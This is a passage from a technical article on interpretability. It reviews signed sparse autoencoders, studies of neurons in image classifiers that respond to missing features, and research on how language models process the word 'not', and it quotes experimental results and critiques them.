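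One signed latent can therefore replace a pair of opposed latents. If a positive-only SAE needs *H* latents, and a fraction *p* of the features come in exactly opposite pairs, a signed SAE needs *H*(1 − *p*/2). With 10,000 features and *p* = 0.2, there are 1,000 pairs and 8,000 single features, so the signed SAE needs 9,000 latents. The dictionary would shrink to half its size only if every feature had an opposite. The signed design's extra thresholds and scales add so few parameters that, for 2,048-dimensional activations, it saves parameters overall once *p* exceeds about 0.003.

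The formula works on artificial data in which every feature has a positive and a negative end. With 128 such features, a signed SAE with 128 latents had a reconstruction error of 0.009963, nearly the same as the 0.009956 of a Gated SAE with 256 latents. A Gated SAE with only 128 latents had an error of 0.012981 and lost the negative ends almost completely.

A second simulation tested detection more directly. The team generated readings from 1,024 imaginary sensors, shifted them up or down along chosen directions, and set each detector's false alarm rate at 1%. The signed SAE detected over 99% of both upward and downward shifts, while the positive-only SAEs stayed close to chance. However, the directions came from another signed SAE trained on the same data. When the team used random directions instead, every method detected only about 1–2% of shifts, even when the positive-only SAEs had twice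 as many latents. So a signed latent can detect a deficit as well as an excess, but only along a direction in its dictionary.

Crowding also makes it harder for one latent to represent both ends of an opposed pair. In a toy model with 16 such pairs in two dimensions, single latents represented whole pairs cleanly only when one pair was active at a time. With two pairs active, fewer than 5% of the pairs had a latent that tracked both ends correctly, although some information about the sign survived.

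### Reconstruction, dead latents and a collapse

The team then trained SAEs on two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. They used three sites in the middle of each model (the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream) and three random seeds. Their main comparison was between a signed SAE with 16,384 latents and a Gated SAE with 32,768, both with about 64 latents active per token.

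The smaller signed SAE explained about as much variance as the larger SAE, with differences in the share explained of −0.008 to +0.022 across the six combinations of model and site. Its fraction of dead latents was lower in all six, by 0.35 to 0.82. At equal width, the signed SAE explained more variance on both MLP outputs and slightly less on both attention outputs. On SmolLM3's residual stream, also at equal width, it explained less variance and had a higher fraction of dead latents.

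On Pythia's MLP output, about 74% of the Gated SAE's latents were dead, which left roughly 8,600 working ones. Almost all of the signed SAE's 16,384 latents were alive, so it had nearly twice as many latents in use despite its nominally smaller dictionary. The width formula therefore doesn't establish that nearly all features in these models come in opposite pairs. Allowing both signs may be what keeps the latents alive, which would be a real benefit, but a different one from merging opposites.

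Signed strengths also don't guarantee a better reconstruction. At full width on the same site, the positive-only Gated SAE explained 71.1% of the variance, compared with 74.1% for the signed version, the Sign-Aware Gated SAE, and 66.6% for AbsTopK, which is also signed.

The Sign-Aware Gated SAE failed at full width on SmolLM3's residual stream. With 64 latents active, it explained none of the variance, while every other method explained at least 99%. In the worst run, its reconstruction was far less accurate than simply predicting the average activation. The failure began within a few steps of when training first allowed the thresholds to change, and it recurred in all 12 confirmation runs.

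Some half-width SAEs also became unstable, so width was not the cause. None of the runs collapsed when training reset the thresholds of dead latents each time it revived them. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* recommends these resets together with small starting thresholds. Someone looking for absences can at least detect such a collapse easily from the reconstruction error.

### Are the two sides of a latent opposites?

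*AbsTopK* uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The man who had traveled across ..." and "The woman who had traveled across ...". Its main example, latent 15741, was positive on "man" and negative on "woman". It looks like a single gender axis, as the motivation for signed SAEs predicts.

But this example is one selected latent, tested on sentences built around the contrast it is supposed to represent. To find out how typical such latents are, the Amazon team ran a blinded audit. They sampled 150 latents that were active with both signs, 25 from each combination of model and site. For each side of a latent, they collected 12 passages, eight with the strongest activity and four chosen at random from the rest. They removed the activity strengths and any label showing which side was which. Two language models from leading labs independently described each side, then judged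 whether the two sides were opposites, related in some other way, or unrelated.

The controls make this audit more informative than most attempts to label latents. The judges also saw sides taken from two random latents, signed latents from AbsTopK, and pairs of Gated SAE latents pointing in nearly opposite directions.

| Sides compared | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Sign-Aware Gated SAE latent | 64% |
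| AbsTopK latent | 59% |
| Near-opposite pair from a Gated SAE | 63% |
| Two random latents | 65% |

The judges reached a consensus on 135 signed latents and found coherent opposites in two of them (1.5%). They found none in random pairings, but the difference is well within chance. Only 36% of the latents had two sides that both judges could even partly interpret. One of the few successes was a latent in Pythia's residual stream that separated concrete, countable plural nouns from abstract ones.

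The judges probably missed some real oppositions. Their agreement was moderate, and when they saw two sets of passages from the *same* side of a latent, they called them related only 75% of the time. But they recognised all four of the clear-cut opposites that the team had planted, so a dictionary full of axes like man versus woman should have scored far above 1.5%.

A third-party summary of the conference version of *AbsTopK* reports a much higher rate than the audit. On Gemma 2 2B, a Gemini model judged that 20.2% of AbsTopK latents at layer 12 had opposite meanings on their two sides, against 2.6% for TopK. Differences in models and judges could explain part of the gap between the summary's figure and the audit's. The audit's figure is easier to interpret because its random pairings show how often its judges would find opposites by chance. Even at the higher rate, about four in five AbsTopK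 latents do not have opposite meanings on their two sides.

A signed latent can combine unrelated features because the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, not opposite meanings within a latent. Two unrelated features that rarely occur together can therefore share a latent with a tolerable loss of accuracy. If their directions have a cosine similarity of *c*, where *c* is zero or negative, the best shared direction misses a fraction (1 + *c*)/2 of them on average. This loss is zero for exactly opposite directions and 50% for directions at right angles. At *c* = −0.6 it is 20%, which may well be acceptable in a small dictionary.

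An attention latent in Pythia-1B illustrates the result. It was positive in sentences about Parent Revolution, a group that campaigns on education reform, and negative in passages about media owned by Rupert Murdoch. It is simpler to suppose that the SAE put two topics on one latent than to invent an axis with these topics at opposite ends.

### One latent as a two-way control

The same latents behaved much more coherently when the Amazon team intervened on them. The team set a latent to seven strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive, while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and recorded how the probability of each next word changed. They then scored how opposite the changes were at the two extremes. A score of 1 means that a positive push raises the probability of exactly the words that a negative push lowers, and −1 means that both pushes change the output in the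 same way.

Signed latents averaged 0.83 overall, ranging from 0.92 to 0.97 across the three sites in Pythia and from 0.52 to 0.80 in SmolLM3. AbsTopK's latents scored similarly, at 0.83 to 0.99. Random directions of the same length scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because adding or subtracting them mostly damaged the model. So adding and subtracting the same vector does not automatically produce a high score.

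The near-opposite pairs from the positive-only Gated SAE also failed, with scores between −0.38 and −0.71. Raising one latent and raising its partner had rather similar effects on the output, where a true axis would have produced opposite ones. Two latents that point in nearly opposite directions are therefore no substitute for a single signed latent when the aim is to turn something up *and* down. (Sun and colleagues' dense latents are a different population, with much stronger evidence that each pair covers a single axis.)

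These interventions are compatible with the audit, because subtracting a direction can reverse the effect of adding it even if neither end matches a concept we can name. Turning down the Parent Revolution latent may well make words about Murdoch more likely, but a negative reading on that latent doesn't mean "the opposite of education reform".

### What a negative strength can mean

Inferring absence from a negative strength is safest when the latent's two ends exclude each other. Latent 15741 is negative on the word "woman", and one token cannot be both "woman" and "man". But the latent still detects the presence of a woman, so it should be near zero on a sentence about a bridge, even though no man is present there either.

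The inference is weaker when the two ends of a direction can occur together. A restaurant review may praise the food (+3) and complain about the waiter (−3). If the model adds both to the same direction, the total is zero, the same as for a review with no opinion. A signed SAE cannot recover the two opinions, since it receives only the total.

A worse error occurs when a latent represents one feature with positive values and an unrelated feature with negative values. Suppose a passage contributes +3 for education reform and −5 for Murdoch's newspapers. The latent's value is then −2, and someone who takes negative values as absences will wrongly conclude that the passage doesn't discuss education reform. According to the audit, a latent's positive and negative sides are usually unrelated.

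A negative value may also mean only that a signal is below average, because the zero point depends on what is subtracted from the activation beforehand. The Sign-Aware Gated SAE subtracts the vector *b*′ before computing feature values, and classical dictionary learning often subtracts the average activation over the whole data set.

Take a model that marks danger along one direction, with 0 for harmless requests, 10 for dangerous ones and 2 for the occasional borderline case. If 30% of the training requests are dangerous and borderline cases are rare enough to ignore, the average is 3. If only 5% are dangerous, the average is 0.5. Here is what each request reads after centring:

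| Request | Signal in the model | Centred on 3 | Centred on 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Borderline | 2 | −1 | +1.5 |
| Dangerous | 10 | +7 | +9.5 |

Both columns use the same model and requests. The borderline request looks like missing danger with the first training set and like danger with the second. With a dead zone from −2 to 2, the harmless request has a strength of −3 in one dictionary and zero in the other.

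In the first column, the signed latent registers an absence that a positive-only latent for danger would miss. The −3 correctly indicates that the request contains less danger than the average request. But the latent would then be active on every harmless request, and a sparse SAE is trained to keep few latents active. If the constant can be set freely during training, placing zero at the most common state usually reduces the number of active latents. For a rare concept, that state is absence, so the latent would again be zero when the concept is absent.

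Inhibited features also tend to remain hidden. In the earlier example, contributions of +5 and −3.5 left latent A at 1.5, which a dead zone from −2 to 2 also sets to zero. The inhibition would have to reach at least −7 before the latent became negative. At −7.5, the latent would be −2.5, the same as one that received −2.5 and no positive input.

Bolik and colleagues' adjective experiment suggests that such overshoot is uncommon, since most of the lost latents they could trace to an earlier layer had pre-activations near zero. A signed SAE with the same threshold in both directions would also have set those latents to zero. The dead zones in trained Sign-Aware Gated SAEs are also wide, typically spanning about 7 to 12 standard deviations of the latent's gate value, so only unusually large values in either direction activate the latent.

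### Directions with a named concept

Difference-in-means directions and linear probes were signed long before these SAEs. To build a difference-in-means direction for danger, a researcher subtracts the average activation on harmless requests from the average on dangerous ones. A natural zero point for readings along this direction is halfway between the two averages. In the example above that is 5, so a harmless request reads −5, a dangerous one +5 and the borderline one −3. A linear probe works much the same way, except that training on the labeled examples sets both the direction and the zero point.

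A negative reading here means that the activation resembles the harmless examples more than the dangerous ones. It has that meaning because a person supplied examples of absence. Replacing harmless recipes with harmless chemistry questions, for example, could change both the direction and the zero point. An input unlike either set, such as a sonnet, will still get a positive or negative reading.

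Someone must first name the concept and find data for it. As *AbsTopK* points out, this limits the method to concepts that a researcher has already thought of, whereas an SAE learns thousands of directions without labels. The SAE's advantage is smaller if the goal is to find absences, because somebody still has to work out what the negative side of each latent stands for, and in the audit the judges usually could not.

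Specifying which concept to look for doesn't help detect inhibition either. A probe for refusal measures only the sum of the contributions to the residual stream, so it gives the same low value whether a refusal signal was cancelled or never arose.

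## Can a neuron respond to something that is missing?

A neuron that encodes an absence is active partly because something is missing from the input, whereas an SAE usually represents a missing concept as a zero. Hesse and colleagues looked for such neurons in image classifiers and found them in most places they checked, though their definition is fairly easy to meet.

### A negative weight and a source of drive

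Let *z*(*x*) be a neuron's activation on an input *x*. The neuron encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of that input, if

*z*(*x* with the concept) < *z*(*x* without it)

The definition is causal, because adding the concept must lower the activation. It is also easy to meet, because a concept can be any family of input patterns that affect the neuron in the same way, whether or not people have a word for it, and the drop can be any size.

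A ReLU neuron can respond to the absence of a concept if it has a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept and a source of positive input. Without the positive input, it stays at zero whether the concept is there or not. The positive input can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer, or the neuron's own bias. A neuron driven by its bias is active on every input that lacks the concept, while one driven by another concept responds to a combination, such as evidence of a setter without evidence of a spaniel.

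Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network that shows both ingredients. Its task was to decide whether a black picture with 8 to 12 red, blue or purple dots also contained one green dot. The weights below are invented to keep the sums simple, but the signs match the trained network's. *C* is the number of non-green dots and *G* the number of green ones:

- "no green" output: 0.1*C* − 3*G*
- "green" output: 3*G* − 0.1*C*

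With ten non-green dots and no green one, the "no green" output is 1. Adding a green dot subtracts 3, which lowers the output to −2. In the trained network, the average output fell from 0.22 to −0.11.

The "green" output also meets the definition. On a picture with ten non-green dots and one green dot, its value is 3 − 1 = 2, and each extra red dot lowers it by 0.1. So it encodes the absence of red dots, even though red dots carry no information about the answer. The trained network did the same, so a neuron can encode an absence that doesn't help with the task.

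Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, had already found this kind of wiring in InceptionV1, a full-sized image classifier. They found that its curve detectors receive negative weights from detectors for curves of the opposite orientation, and that its separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other over three layers. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, put negative weights at half of the learned weights in a typical network.

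### What the usual tools show instead

Attribution methods divide a model's output among the parts of its input. Hesse and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, which compares each pixel with a baseline. Their baseline was black, so a black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero. In the picture with ten non-green dots, each dot gets +0.1 towards "no green" and the rest of the picture gets zero. Someone reading this map would conclude that the red and blue dots made the network rule out a green one.

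Feature visualisation looks for the input that activates a neuron most, either by searching a data set or by optimising an image. For a neuron that responds to the absence of green dots, this input is a picture full of red and blue dots. The picture has no green dots, but it also has no triangles, and nothing in it shows which absence activates the neuron.

A label written from the most activating examples would be "red and blue dots" for the same reason. Weakly activating examples don't help much if a ReLU follows the neuron, because a picture with a green dot and an empty picture would both give zero.

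Counterfactual explanations, which identify a change to the input that would change the network's output, come closer. When Hesse and colleagues applied one to their network, the explanation correctly picked out the green dot, but it could not show whether the network relied on the dot's presence, its absence or both.

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a related method built around missing evidence, which it calls *pertinent negatives*, a term from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu rather than pneumonia, and the missing sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives. The method searches for a small addition to the input that would change a classifier's prediction, and it penalizes additions that make the input less like real data. For one handwritten 3, the addition was a short horizontal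 line at the top, which would have made it a 5.

*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argued that finding a pertinent negative, a feature whose absence is necessary for a model's decision, is equivalent to finding a counterfactual. A pertinent negative explains one decision about one input, but doesn't identify the neurons that respond to the missing feature.

### Two adjustments and their costs

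Hesse and colleagues propose two changes to the standard tools. The first, non-target attribution, keeps the same output but runs the attribution on inputs from other classes. In a picture that contains a green dot, the dot gets an attribution of −3 towards "no green", which is the inhibition that the earlier map could not show. For a dog classifier, one would attribute the "Irish setter" score on photographs of spaniels and look for strongly negative regions.

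This roughly doubled the computation needed for one experiment with two classes, and computing every map is impractical for the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Hesse and colleagues therefore took the ten patches of ImageNet photographs that least activated each channel (a detector that an image network applies at every position) and computed maps only for the photographs containing those patches. The average negative attribution was 178 for these photographs and 112 for random ones. The random photographs' average is high, so a negative attribution can be noise. The method also depends on the comparison images, so it cannot find the absence of a green dot if none of them contains one.

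Visualisation by minimisation means searching for the input that gives a neuron its *lowest* pre-activation. This takes little compute because a single pass through a data set can find both the lowest and highest values, but the results can be hard to interpret.

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) doubt that the images that give a neuron its lowest values mean much on their own. A ReLU turns all negative values into zero, so a network doesn't learn negative weights in order to produce large negative numbers.

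They also tested whether people could predict these images by showing 48 participants six images that strongly activated a feature and asking them to pick, from nine others, the one that would activate it most and the one that would activate it least. Participants were good at picking the most activating image in all three layers tested, but they were significantly better at picking the least activating one in the first layer than in the middle and late layers. In the first layer, the opposite of orange above black is roughly black above orange, but no such rule seems to hold for complex features. The judges in the audit of signed latents had similar difficulty.

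This is a good reason not to interpret the lowest-activating images as opposites. They may still inhibit the neuron, which a researcher can test by adding them to an image that activates it.

### Patches pasted into photographs

Hesse and colleagues ran that test on three ImageNet classifiers: the convolutional networks VGG19 and ResNet-50, and the transformer ViT-B/16. For each channel or neuron in the final layer before the classifier's output, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each. The table gives the mean activations, which are comparable only within a row.

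| Classifier | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The random patches control for the damage that any pasted square does to a photograph. On VGG19, they lowered activation by 0.30, while the least activating patches lowered it by 2.04. The effect on the transformer is less clear because even its most activating patches lowered activation slightly.

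The experiment also distinguishes inhibition from non-overlap. An earlier method by Mu and Andreas describes neurons with logical formulas that can include NOT, but its NOT means only that a concept doesn't overlap with the neuron's active regions in the images. A ship detector could be labeled "NOT grass" just because ships rarely appear on lawns. Pasting in the concepts that this method marked with NOT lowered VGG19's activation to 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same channels.

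The least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most channels encode absences. But for the two convolutional networks, the method would produce similar counts even if the channels didn't encode absences. The researchers chose patches that barely activated each channel, then measured the channel's average activation over the whole image. Pasting such a patch into an image should therefore lower the average, unless the new surroundings change the patch's effect.

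Hesse and colleagues tested whether this inhibition also changes the model's prediction. For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important channel and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches around the border. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing a spaniel's face both inhibits a setter channel and provides evidence for "spaniel". When the patches could lower activations but not raise them, the prediction changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. So inhibition does affect predictions, but most of the 84% came from activations that the patches raised.

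Hesse and colleagues give three examples of channels that respond to one class and are inhibited by features of closely related classes. One channel is active for Border collies and inhibited by parts of Leonbergers, which could help the model tell the two breeds apart. However, the researchers picked three patches out of eight by hand for each example. For two of the channels they also show all eight, which include several unrelated concepts.

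### A missing sticker as evidence

In a public collection of skin photographs, some images of benign lesions contain colourful stickers, and classifiers can learn to treat a sticker as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this flaw by using a training set in which every benign image had an artificial sticker and no malignant image did.

A standard remedy penalises the classifier during training if the sticker's pixels contribute to the correct answer. Suppose a sticker adds 2 to the "benign" score and subtracts 2 from the "malignant" score. Since all the images with stickers are benign, the penalty removes the +2 but leaves the −2. The classifier no longer counts a sticker as evidence for "benign", but still counts a missing one as evidence for "malignant". Non-target attribution makes the −2 visible, so the researchers added a second penalty on it. These are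 the shares of images that each version classified correctly:

| Training | Benign, sticker | Benign, no sticker | Malignant, no sticker | Malignant, sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Penalty on presence | 96% | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Penalties on presence and absence | 91% | 74% | 88% | 43% |

The standard penalty alone does not repair the classifier. Adding a sticker to malignant images lowered accuracy from 88% to 17%, as the last column shows. Testing only on images without stickers would miss most of this problem, because average accuracy there was 77%.

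With both penalties, average accuracy on images without stickers was 81%, the same as for a classifier trained without the bias. Hesse and colleagues conclude from this that their method removed the bias. But a sticker still lowered accuracy on malignant images from 88% to 43%, so the second penalty removed only part of the bias. In a repeat with a vision transformer, the second penalty raised average accuracy from 56% to 60% on the reversed arrangement, where only malignant images had stickers.

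The definition of encoded absence requires adding a concept without changing anything else, which nobody can do exactly in a photograph. A pasted patch covers what was there, and removing an object leaves a gap that must be filled. The researchers knew what this classifier relied on, so they could check how much the approximation matters. Adding the sticker itself to malignant images lowered the "malignant" score from −0.06 to −0.73. Pasting in the least activating patches lowered it to −0.98, which is similar but somewhat overstates the effect.

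### Images that excite and inhibit at once

Hamblin and colleagues propose studying inhibition through *maximally tense images*, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit the same feature. The negative weights keep the feature from responding to such an image by mistake. For example, a banana detector should not respond to a duck's bill, even though the bill has a similar colour and curve.

To find tense images, they estimate each earlier neuron's contribution to the feature by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the feature with respect to that activation. They add up the positive and negative contributions separately, and call an image tense if both totals are large. Latent A from the earlier example, with contributions of +5 and −3.5, would qualify. The approximation works well between inner layers, but poorly from pixels or through batch normalisation, a common component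 of image networks.

Some tense images for one of InceptionV1's curve detectors contained one curve that excited the neuron and another, elsewhere in the image, that inhibited it. In others, the same spot both excited and inhibited the neuron, which makes those images harder to interpret.

Inhibition can be part of what a network has to compute. Suppose an output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. A network can add the inputs and subtract twice the value of a neuron that is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. That gives 1 − 0 = 1 when one input is on and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are. When both are on, the positive and negative contributions have to cancel for the output to be correct.

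The same pattern arises when a network represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Hamblin and colleagues trained toy networks to compute the absolute value of six independent inputs, which takes 12 hidden neurons to do exactly. With 12, each input affected only its own output. With 10, 8 or 6, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the inhibition kept the excitation from producing a false response. A researcher who looked for meaning in one of these effects would be misled.

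This complicates the results from ImageNet too. A ReLU outputs zero for both −0.1 and −2, so a network can often overcorrect for cross-talk with little harm to its performance. An irrelevant concept would then lower a neuron's pre-activation and meet the definition of an encoded absence, even though detecting its absence doesn't help the network.

If superposition is responsible, the same images should be tense for many unrelated features. Hamblin and colleagues tested 20 random neurons per layer and found that the most activating images were nearly all different from one neuron to the next. But in the deeper layers, the images with the largest contributions overlapped heavily. Some of these images showed only a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle, yet ranked in the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 features. This evidence is indirect, but it concerns deep layers, and Hesse and colleagues'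 main results come from the last layer.

They reply that their definition applies to any direction in activation space as well as to single neurons, and that a neuron with several meanings encodes several absences. The first point helps only if someone can find the right directions, which SAEs are meant to do.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a positive-only SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. One of the most important latents for recognising a rabbit was active in the parts of the picture outside the rabbit, but only if the picture contained one. When the researchers masked the rabbit, the latent became inactive. They found similar latents for foxes, cats and other classes, and named them "Elsewhere" concepts.

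Such a latent is active when the picture contains a rabbit, but only at positions where the rabbit is absent. Its heatmap highlights the background, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model recognises rabbits by the grass around them.

### Does this carry over to language models?

Hesse and colleagues tested only image models and left language models to future work. Attribution graphs contain negative edges between language-model features, but such an edge describes an effect on one prompt rather than what a neuron generally responds to.

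Experiments on negative pre-activations in language models provide related evidence. Many current models have replaced ReLU, which turns every negative pre-activation into zero, with smooth functions such as SiLU, which turns −1 into −0.27 and −4 into −0.07. Different negative values can therefore have different effects. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activations departed most from a bell curve, and set only their negative pre-activations to zero. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B then became much worse at telling a grammatical sentence from a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

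As a control, Kong and colleagues also set negative values to zero in the neurons whose activations were closest to a bell curve, adding neurons until the damage to general text prediction matched that from the original 1%. In Llama this took about 40% of the neurons. Grammar stayed largely intact, but errors on eight tests of reasoning and comprehension rose by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the original 1%. So negative values carry information that a label based on the highest activations would miss. But setting them all to zero cannot show which concepts produced them. A neuron could give "the" and "of" different negative values without encoding the absence of anything.

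*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) gives another reason to distrust labels based on the texts that activate a neuron most. Its method splits each neuron's weights into several interpretable directions without running the model on any text. In head-to-head comparisons, descriptions based on these directions won two to three times as often as descriptions optimised on the most activating texts. Those texts evidently leave out much of what a neuron does, though what they leave out need not be a response to something missing.

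The definition is also hard to apply to language models because the sign of a neuron's activation can be ambiguous. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that if an activation function is symmetric around zero, a neuron may represent a concept's presence with negative values and its absence with positive ones. The gated neurons in models such as Llama and Gemma have a similar ambiguity. Each neuron multiplies a gate value by a second reading of the residual stream, then adds its output vector to the stream, scaled by the product. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of both the second reading's weights and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

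Suppose the gate value is 2 and a concept raises the second reading from 1 to 3. The neuron's activation rises from 2 to 6, and it adds 6*v* to the stream, where *v* is its output vector. In a second model, the signs of the second reading and the output vector are both reversed. The same concept now lowers the activation from −2 to −6, but the neuron still adds −6 × (−*v*) = 6*v*. By the definition, the first neuron encodes the concept's presence and the second its absence, yet the two models give identical outputs on every input. A drop in a gated neuron's activation is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing what the neuron adds to the stream.

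## How do language models process the word "not"?

The word "not" makes an absence explicit, and deleting the word gives a matching sentence for comparison. Researchers therefore know what the model should leave out, but they still disagree about how it processes the negation.

### Two routes to the same answer

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, study prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They point out that "not" doesn't fit the usual account of factual recall. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" each make "Italy" more likely, and the model can add up their contributions. But "not" can apply to anything, so it doesn't make any particular answer more likely until the model combines it with "amphibian".

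On the suppression account, the model promotes animals in general and then suppresses amphibians. On the construction account, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes mammals and other suitable animals.

Suppression and construction can produce the same output. Suppose "dog" ends up with a score of 3 and "frog" with a score of 0. If the model used suppression, both words rose to 3 and a later step subtracted 3 from "frog", whereas if it used construction, "frog" never rose. Only the intermediate steps show which happened.

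A model could plausibly process "not an amphibian" by first promoting amphibians and then suppressing them. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) found this mechanism in a different task, in which Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B list three cities in a country without repeating one. At every step, the MLP layers promoted all three cities, including those already listed. In late layers, attention then lowered the scores of the cities already listed, and the MLPs amplified the effect.

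### How often models ignore "not"

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of prompts by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into prompts from six existing benchmarks. For example, a model that had answered "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" then had to answer "What is not the capital of Spain?"

The eight models repeated their answer in 37% to 71% of cases, counting only questions they had first answered correctly. Gemma 3 27B did best, repeating its answer least often, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. When a model did change its answer, the new one was nearly always the right kind of thing, such as another city.

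These rates probably overstate the problem, because people rarely ask questions such as what is *not* the capital of Spain. Yoon and colleagues used a language model to filter the questions for grammar and clear meaning, but told it to accept unnatural ones. A person asked such a question in a chat might well assume the "not" was a mistake and answer "Madrid".

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, used more natural sentences, asking 16 models whether they agreed that "They should" or "They should not" do something in 14 moral dilemmas. Disagreeing with "should not" counted as supporting the action, so a consistent model would support the action equally often in both versions. Four small open models supported it 24% of the time in the affirmative version and 77% in the negated one.

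The 77% figure is an upper bound on endorsement, since a model can reject a prohibition without endorsing the action. Human coders found that the agree-or-disagree measure overcounted endorsement by 38%. Commercial models were mostly steadier, but agreement between models fell from 73% to 59%. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive to the framing than the non-reasoning version.

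*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether a prefix or the word "not" expresses the negation. A failure rate under negation therefore reflects both the type of question and the model.

### A correct process that gets outvoted

Zhou and colleagues tested six open models of roughly 7 billion parameters on 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contained "not" and the other usually had a word like "indeed" in its place. All six were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. A model was correct if it scored the right one of two candidate words higher, so guessing would yield 50%.

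| Model | Correct, affirmative | Correct, negated | Negated, late attention cut | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% | 97.5% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 95.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 97.8% |

The sensitivity scores in the last column are why Zhou and colleagues don't conclude that the models ignore "not". Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which "not" shifted the two scores in the right direction. If "frog" beats "dog" by 9 to 4 in the affirmative prompt and by 7 to 6 in the negated one, the model still answers the negated prompt wrongly, but the pair counts as sensitive because the model's preference for "frog" has shrunk from 5 to 1. Sensitivity is a lenient measure, since a pair would also count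 if the preference shrank only from 5 to 4.9.

The models respond to "not" internally, but an opposing influence outweighs that response. To find this influence, Zhou and colleagues restricted attention in the later layers so that the final token could attend only to itself and the first token of the prompt. This change is fairly mild, since the final token normally gives those two positions 64% to 80% of its attention.

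Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, by 8 to 21 percentage points, and accuracy on affirmative prompts barely fell. The researchers attribute the errors to attention heads that follow a shortcut from "amphibian" to "frog". They chose each model's best cut-off layer on the same prompts they used to measure the gain, so the result is somewhat inflated. Even with this improvement, about a third of the answers were wrong.

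A bias towards the affirmative answer fits the evidence from OLMo 2's training better than guessing does, though guessing could also produce an accuracy near 50%. In copies of the model saved at different stages of training, accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early on and then rose again.

### From "not a gas" to "solid"

Zhou and colleagues traced the correct process mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Attention first copies information about "not" to the phrase it negates. By layer 4 of 32, a simple classifier applied to the residual stream at "amphibian" could distinguish negated prompts from affirmative ones almost perfectly.

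Attention in the middle layers then carries a combined representation to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Cutting attention around layer 14 sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts, and so did patching in attention outputs from the affirmative run. But accuracy rose when attention was cut around layer 17, where the shortcut heads are.

The researchers applied the logit lens to the attention outputs to find out what the middle layers carry. For "not a gas" the outputs promoted "solid", for "not in Asia" they promoted "America", and for "not located near the ocean" they promoted "inland". When the prompt excluded Europe, some outputs also pushed down "Europeans" and "europe", a sign of suppression.

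A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then labeled the ten most promoted words at each layer from 10 to 18. In over 80% of examples, it found at least one word related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not a gas". The same procedure on the most suppressed words found evidence of suppression in over 30% of examples. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both construction and suppression, and that construction is more central.

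The comparison between 80% and 30% is not quite fair. An example needed only one hit among up to 90 words, and far more words fit "not a gas" than relate to gases. The labeling instructions were also lenient, since they listed "commercial" and "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". A better argument for construction is that the hits peak at layer 14, where cutting attention did the most damage.

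In the last step, MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 turn the combined representation into an answer. The researchers used SAEs to look for the latents responsible. For a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, they found a latent that promotes "Windows" and ".exe". For "not gases at room temperature", they found one that promotes "metal" and "silver".

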